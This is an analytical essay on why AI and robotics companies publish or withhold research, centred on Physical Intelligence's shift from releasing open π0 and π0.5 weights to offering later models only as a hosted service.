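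The share of conference papers with an industry author also depends on how many papers everyone else writes. The five conferences that Coakley and colleagues studied grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. If, for example, companies had contributed to 40% of 5,000 papers at the peak and 30% of 12,000 later, their share would have fallen by a quarter even as their papers rose from 2,000 to 3,600.

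The papers companies still publish have become easier to check. Coakley and colleagues used a language model to search each paper for seven things that help others repeat the work, such as code, public data and hardware details. They compared company papers with purely academic ones, year by year and conference by conference. Academic papers did better from 2014 to 2017, but company papers have done better since 2018. Over the whole decade, the two were about equal.

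Coakley and colleagues suggest that the remaining company papers may describe work that is essentially academic or no longer gives the company an advantage, so the company can share the code freely. If so, a company can release more code each year and still reveal less of the work that does give it an advantage. Counting papers or open repositories would not show this.

Companies also differ in what they choose to publish. Strauss and colleagues, who divide each paper among its authors' employers, credit Google with 969 papers over the period and OpenAI with only 64. But other researchers cited OpenAI's papers 278 times each on average, compared with 72 times for Google's and 22 for the universities'. A few papers can attract a great deal of attention to a company, probably enough for recruiting.

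Companies also publish little about problems with products in use. Strauss and colleagues found 8 company papers on misinformation and 53 from universities, although the universities wrote only a little over twice as many papers overall. On medical uses, the counts were 9 and 53. The differences are smaller across all the high-risk subjects, which made up 4% of company papers and 6% of academic ones. Companies know most about how their own products fail because they have the users' data, but they also have the most to lose if others find out. A robotics company with machines in customers' buildings will be in the same position.

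### Companies that sell and still publish

Drug companies publish in top medical journals about products they already sell or are about to sell. Economists usually see such papers as a way to attract scientists and get access to outside knowledge. In *Getting Competition Down to a Science*, Polidoro and Theeke (2012) argue that companies also publish to compete with rivals. A company publishes to help the US Food and Drug Administration and doctors judge its drug. When articles appear about a competing drug, the company has to publish its own to show that its drug is different, or doctors may treat the two as interchangeable.

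On this account, competition increases publishing. This does not contradict the inequality, which assumes that a publication helps rivals catch up, because a clinical trial reveals little that they can copy. Rivals learn how well the drug works, but a patent normally stops them from making it.

A robotics company could publish equivalent evidence about its robots, such as how often they fail, how long they run without help and what happens when a person walks past. Buyers need this information because they can learn almost nothing about reliability from videos. If one company published it, its competitors would feel pressure to do the same, much as Polidoro and Theeke describe. But no regulator has to approve a laundry-folding model before it goes on sale, so nothing forces any company to publish first. Patents also do little to protect training methods, so the company would have to publish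 its evidence without revealing those methods.

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, is closer to robotics. It began charging passengers around Phoenix in December 2018. In August 2019 it released a dataset for researchers with 1,000 recordings of its cars in traffic, each 20 seconds long, or about 5.6 hours in total. It has added more since. Waymo's cars had driven 10 million miles by October 2018, which would take 400,000 hours at an assumed average of 25 miles an hour, so the first release equaled roughly one hour for every 70,000 the cars had driven by then.

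Those hours of recordings were far more useful to a university than to a competitor. Waymo had chosen and labeled them carefully, so a small lab could use them to test a new method and compare it with others. The licence allowed only non-commercial use. A rival that wants to sell rides, as Waymo does, still needs cars, sensors, permits and driving software, and Waymo has kept its own software private. Waymo also runs contests based on the data, where it can see what methods outsiders are trying and whom it might want to hire.

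Waymo also publishes evidence about safety, as a drug company does. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re, it compared insurance claims over 25.3 million driverless miles with those for human drivers and found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for injuries. Waymo has an interest in the result, but regulators and passengers want this information, and it doesn't help a competitor build a driverless car.

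Some AI companies have gone further and released the weights of models like the ones they sell. DeepSeek charges for access to its models but also lets anyone download many of them. Google sells Gemini and gives away the smaller Gemma models, one of which Physical Intelligence has built on. The French company Mistral released its first models openly in 2023, sold a large model only as a service in early 2024, and returned to releasing a large model under the open Apache 2.0 license by the end of 2025.

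These companies don't all open their models for the same reasons. Google gives away some models but keeps its best ones closed. Mistral and DeepSeek compete with richer American companies, and open weights let them reach customers who want to run a model themselves. Mistral's policy changes show that a company can become more open after it starts selling. Distance from the market alone doesn't easily explain this, but it would make more sense if competitors' good open models had made Mistral's own weights less valuable to keep private. Runway, which entered robotics late and had a small lead, faced similar conditions when it opened Praxis-1.

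A company that gives away a large language model can still charge customers for running it, but a robotics company may not have that option. DeepSeek's R1 model has 671 billion parameters, so customers who download it need several expensive chips or have to pay someone to run it, and DeepSeek can compete for that work. A robot model can be far smaller. The open version of π0 runs on a single graphics card, which a customer could put inside the robot. A developer that gives away such a model has much less left to sell, unless customers need help with fine-tuning.

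## Physical Intelligence from open weights to a paid service, 2024 to 2026

Physical Intelligence, Finn's company, has moved towards the market since the 2025 interview and has become less open with its model weights. It released the weights of its first two main models, π0 and π0.5, within about five months of announcing each. By early November 2026 it had released no weights for the models that followed, though it continued to publish papers on how it trains them. In October 2026 it began offering its latest models as a hosted service.

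### What the company released, and when

Most of the dates below come from the list of announcements that Physical Intelligence keeps on its website.

| Model or service | Announced | Paper | Code and weights | What outsiders can learn about the recipe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 31 October 2024 | Yes | 4 February 2025, after about three months | The design, the training method and the sources of robot data |
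| π0.5 | 22 April 2025 | Yes | September 2025, after about five months, with some parts missing | The design and the kinds of data |
| π0.6 | November 2025 | A model card (a short technical description) | None by early November 2026 | An outline, including a larger base model than π0.5 had |
| π\*0.6, a version that learns from practice | 17 November 2025 | Yes | None by early November 2026 | The practice method, with formulas and settings |
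| π0.7 | 16 April 2026 | Yes | None by early November 2026 | The size of each part, the prompt format, many training settings and the kinds of data |
| Pi API beta | 13 October 2026 | An announcement | Hosted access only | How to use the models |

The list of announcements leaves out even the September 2025 release of π0.5, so it can't show whether later weights are available. According to RepoPilot, a service that summarizes code repositories, the last major additions to the company's repository, openpi, date from September 2025. LLM Reference's *Physical Intelligence Models*, a catalogue entry last refreshed on 27 August 2026, lists only π0 and π0.5 as open models. The developer who posted *pi0.5 base*, a converted copy of π0.5, also checked the online folder where the company stores its weights and named only those two families.

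The latest evidence is from 7 November 2026, when Enterprise DNA, a website that automatically collects GitHub statistics, reported that nobody had changed Physical Intelligence's repository for 74 days. Adding a model would normally require changing the code or the instructions, so π0.6 and π0.7 were almost certainly still closed.

Both earlier releases were also of the newest model Physical Intelligence had announced. The company released π0 eleven weeks before announcing π0.5, and π0.5 about two months before announcing π0.6. From February to April 2025, and again from September to November, anyone could therefore download the best model the company had shown in public, though it may have had better ones in the laboratory. Since April 2026, the models available to download have been two generations behind.

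The release of π0.5 was already less complete than its paper. According to *π₀.₅ (Pi05)*, the model's page in Hugging Face's LeRobot library, the company left out subtask prediction, which breaks an instruction such as "clean the kitchen" into steps, and action tokenization, which turns movements into word-like units. An outsider with the weights could fine-tune the part that produces movements, but would have to rebuild what was left out.

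### What the later papers give away

A rival can still learn a lot from the papers. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) explains in detail how the robots' practice attempts, which people had marked as successes or failures, improve the model. The researchers train a second model, called a value function, to estimate from the camera images how much longer the robot needs to finish. They use these estimates to label each movement as better or worse than expected, then train the robot model on all the labelled movements. When the robot is in use, they prompt the model for movements of the better kind.

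Suppose the value function expects a robot to need 500 more steps to finish folding a box. After 50 steps, it should need 450. If it now needs only 400, the movements it just made were good, and if it has dropped the box and needs 550, they were bad. The researchers use this comparison to learn from failed attempts, which simpler methods discard or mostly ignore.

The paper gives the formulas for all this and details such as the 201 intervals into which the value function sorts its estimates, which was enough for outsiders to build on. exla-ai posted *OpenPIE-0.6* on Hugging Face, with weights for a robot model and a value function, and calls it the first fully open-source version of π0.6. It may not work as well as the original, for which Amin and colleagues started from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations.

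*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes the next model just as specifically. It has about 5 billion parameters, of which 860 million belong to the part that produces movements. Besides an instruction, the model can take a picture, generated by a separate image model, of how the scene should look a few seconds later. The researchers included such pictures in only 25% of the training examples. The pictures made the model's task easier, because it only had to work out which movement connects two images. Without the paper, a rival might need several expensive training runs to find a setting like the 25% share.

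The same paper also shows the value of data that a rival can't copy. Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 partly on recordings of the company's earlier models attempting tasks, including attempts π\*0.6 made while practising. With these recordings, one general model matched the specialized versions of π\*0.6 at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry. When the researchers left the recordings out, performance fell on each of those tasks. A competitor can label its own robots' attempts in the same way, but first it needs robots that have made many attempts.

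Physical Intelligence stopped releasing its finished models and their code but continued to publish its methods. Between November 2025 and April 2026 its researchers wrote at least four papers, on practice, learning from videos of people, memory and π0.7. The announcement of π0.7 links to the paper, whereas the 2025 announcement of π0's release linked to the code repository. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) ends with an email address for companies that want to apply "models like π0.7" to real work.

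Physical Intelligence's publishing may also be starting to change. The company lists no new research between 16 April and 13 October 2026. This is weak evidence, because it also went more than five months without an entry in 2025. But if the hosted service runs a model newer than π0.7, the company is offering customers something it hasn't yet described in a paper.

### Robots at work for customers

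In January 2026, Hausman said the company did not yet know what it would sell. The following month, Physical Intelligence published accounts by two companies that were already using π0.6 on robots in customers' buildings.

Weave Robotics uses Physical Intelligence's model to fold laundry in a San Francisco laundromat, and remote staff take over when the robot gets stuck. Ultra uses it to pack online orders in warehouses, and published a video of a full shift that it described as 96.4% autonomous. If that figure is a share of time, as in Weave's charts, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Physical Intelligence published both partners' own accounts to attract more customers, and nobody independent seems to have measured the results.

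Physical Intelligence trained one version of π0.6 with Weave's recordings in the first stage of training and another without them. Adding the recordings cut the number of missed grasps by 42% and halved the number of times a person had to step in. Training on Ultra's recordings also increased the number of items Ultra's robots packed per hour. Ultra said that each time a person corrects one of its robots, the correction produces new data for the next model. This is the cycle Hausman described to Sequoia Capital, already working on a small scale. Physical Intelligence's newest weights may therefore reflect data collected in its partners' buildings.

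The accounts don't show that experience in one business helps in another. Weave's data helped with laundry, and Ultra's helped with packing. If the benefit stays within each task, a rival with its own warehouse partner could catch up in warehouses without any laundry data.

The hosted service extended this arrangement to more companies. Before the launch, Physical Intelligence gave a small group early access to see whether they could improve their robots without its help. Almond, which makes a two-armed robot, needed four days of fine-tuning to get its robot to smooth parts for other robots of the same kind. Physical Intelligence plans to "continue enabling access to our latest and most capable models", which does not commit it to releasing their weights.

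It isn't clear how much the service will earn. In *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, published by the Chinese technology news site 钛媒体 on 24 October 2026, an entrepreneur pointed out that Physical Intelligence had published no price and that developers had to apply for access. Four days later Dina, citing Bloomberg, reported that the company was seeking at least $1 billion and that two existing investors, Avenir and Lux Capital, were in talks to lead the round. Skild AI, its closest competitor, had said in September that its revenue was running at more than $100 million a year.

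Physical Intelligence was still pre-commercial in October 2026 by the definition used so far, because it had no revenue. But its partners were earning money with robots that ran its models, and a rival was selling a similar product, so it no longer resembled the company in Finn's answer. In the model of publishing described earlier, those changes raise both the chance that somebody succeeds and the share that the lab could lose.

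### Why the weights stopped

Physical Intelligence doesn't appear to have said why it hasn't released π0.6 or π0.7, or to have ruled out releasing them. We can only compare the possible reasons with what the company did.

The release of π0.6 may simply be late. After announcing each model, the company took 96 days to release π0 and 132 to 161 days to release π0.5, depending on the date in September. At the slower pace, π0.6 would have come out by the end of April 2026 and π0.7 by late September. On 7 November, π0.6 was still unreleased, 355 days after its announcement. Two releases are too few to establish a normal delay, and the second took longer than the first, so a very late release is still possible. But if the company were only waiting for its models to become less valuable, it could have released π0.6 when it announced π0.7, and it didn't.

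Releases also take engineers' time. Enterprise DNA counted 254 open issues in Physical Intelligence's repository in November, and users waited a median of 52 days for a first reply. Newer models would be more work to support. To use every feature of π0.7, an outsider would need the model that draws the pictures and another that chooses the next step. However, Ai and colleagues trained π0.7 to work when parts of its input are missing, so the company could release the main model alone, much as it did with π0.5. It could also offer no support. In 2025 Physical Intelligence called openpi an experiment and didn't expect every attempt to use it to succeed. Support work might explain a delay of some months, but it doesn't explain a year's delay very well for a company raising a billion dollars.

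The company argues that developers need the service because they find it hard to adapt a model themselves. A researcher told 钛媒体 that many hardware companies would rather try the service than build a team to train models. Others interviewed for the same article had doubts. Robot makers might pay to test their machines with the service but find a continuing fee too expensive once the robots were in use. Factories and public bodies often can't send their data off-site, so they would need to run the model themselves. An engineer called Gashero warned that a company uploading its recordings could improve a model that its competitors also use.

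Customer demand therefore supports both hosted services and open weights. People still want the weights that are available, and Hugging Face counted 21,342 downloads of LeRobot's copy of π0.5 in a single month. A company can also publish its weights and still offer a hosted service, as DeepSeek does. That would be harder with π0.7, because many customers could run such a small model themselves, and another company could host it the day after its release and charge less.

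That makes commercial interest the most convincing explanation. It accounts for both what the company kept back and when. Open weights would compete directly with the service, whereas a paper on learning from practice mainly helps rivals that already have robots practising. The change also came before the company had anything to sell, which fits the model, in which a better chance of success can be enough to make publishing against a company's interest. By the time Physical Intelligence announced π0.6, its models had begun to do useful work.

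Physical Intelligence probably also gains less from releasing weights than it once did. In early 2025 it had no hosted service, and releasing π0 was a practical way to find out what people outside the company could do with the model. Now that it can host its models, it learns what customers want without giving the models away. A robot that depends on a distant computer has to keep moving while it waits for a response. The company published a method for this in June 2025 and trained π0.7 to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

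Partners' data may be another obstacle to releasing the newest weights. If those weights reflect recordings from Ultra's warehouses, a release would pass some of what Ultra learned to its competitors. Ultra might well object, and a contract might forbid it. This is a guess, and it can't be the whole explanation, because Physical Intelligence also had versions of π0.6 whose first stage of training used neither partner's recordings.

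Physical Intelligence's public statements changed along with its releases. When it released π0 in February 2025, the company wrote that "the robotics community will need to work together" and compared its hopes for openpi with the many applications that had grown out of open-source language models. A year later, it wanted roboticists to use its models as software developers use "API-based LLMs", language models that stay on their owners' computers. Neither statement mentions competitors, but the company's example of how a technology spreads had changed from open models to paid access to closed ones.

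Physical Intelligence still explains its methods publicly, and outsiders could learn more about how it trains its robots in 2026 than in 2024. *From π0 to π0.7*, a tutorial by an outside researcher, traces the design of each model using mainly the official posts and papers. But while people could run the company's best model on their own computers in October 2025, they can't do so with its current best model. University laboratories without large training budgets lose the most because, unlike rich competitors, they can't turn a paper into a model of that size.

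Other companies' releases will affect how much Physical Intelligence gains by keeping π0.6 closed. Runway reports that Praxis-1, which anyone can download, outperforms every open vision-language-action model on the RoboLab-120 leaderboard. One of the first companies to try it was Ultra, apparently the same company that packs orders with π0.6. If customers can get an equally good model for free, Physical Intelligence would lose little by releasing π0.6, and Habibi's theory predicts that it would. If it still kept π0.6 closed, competition would be a less convincing explanation, and the guess about partners' data would look stronger.
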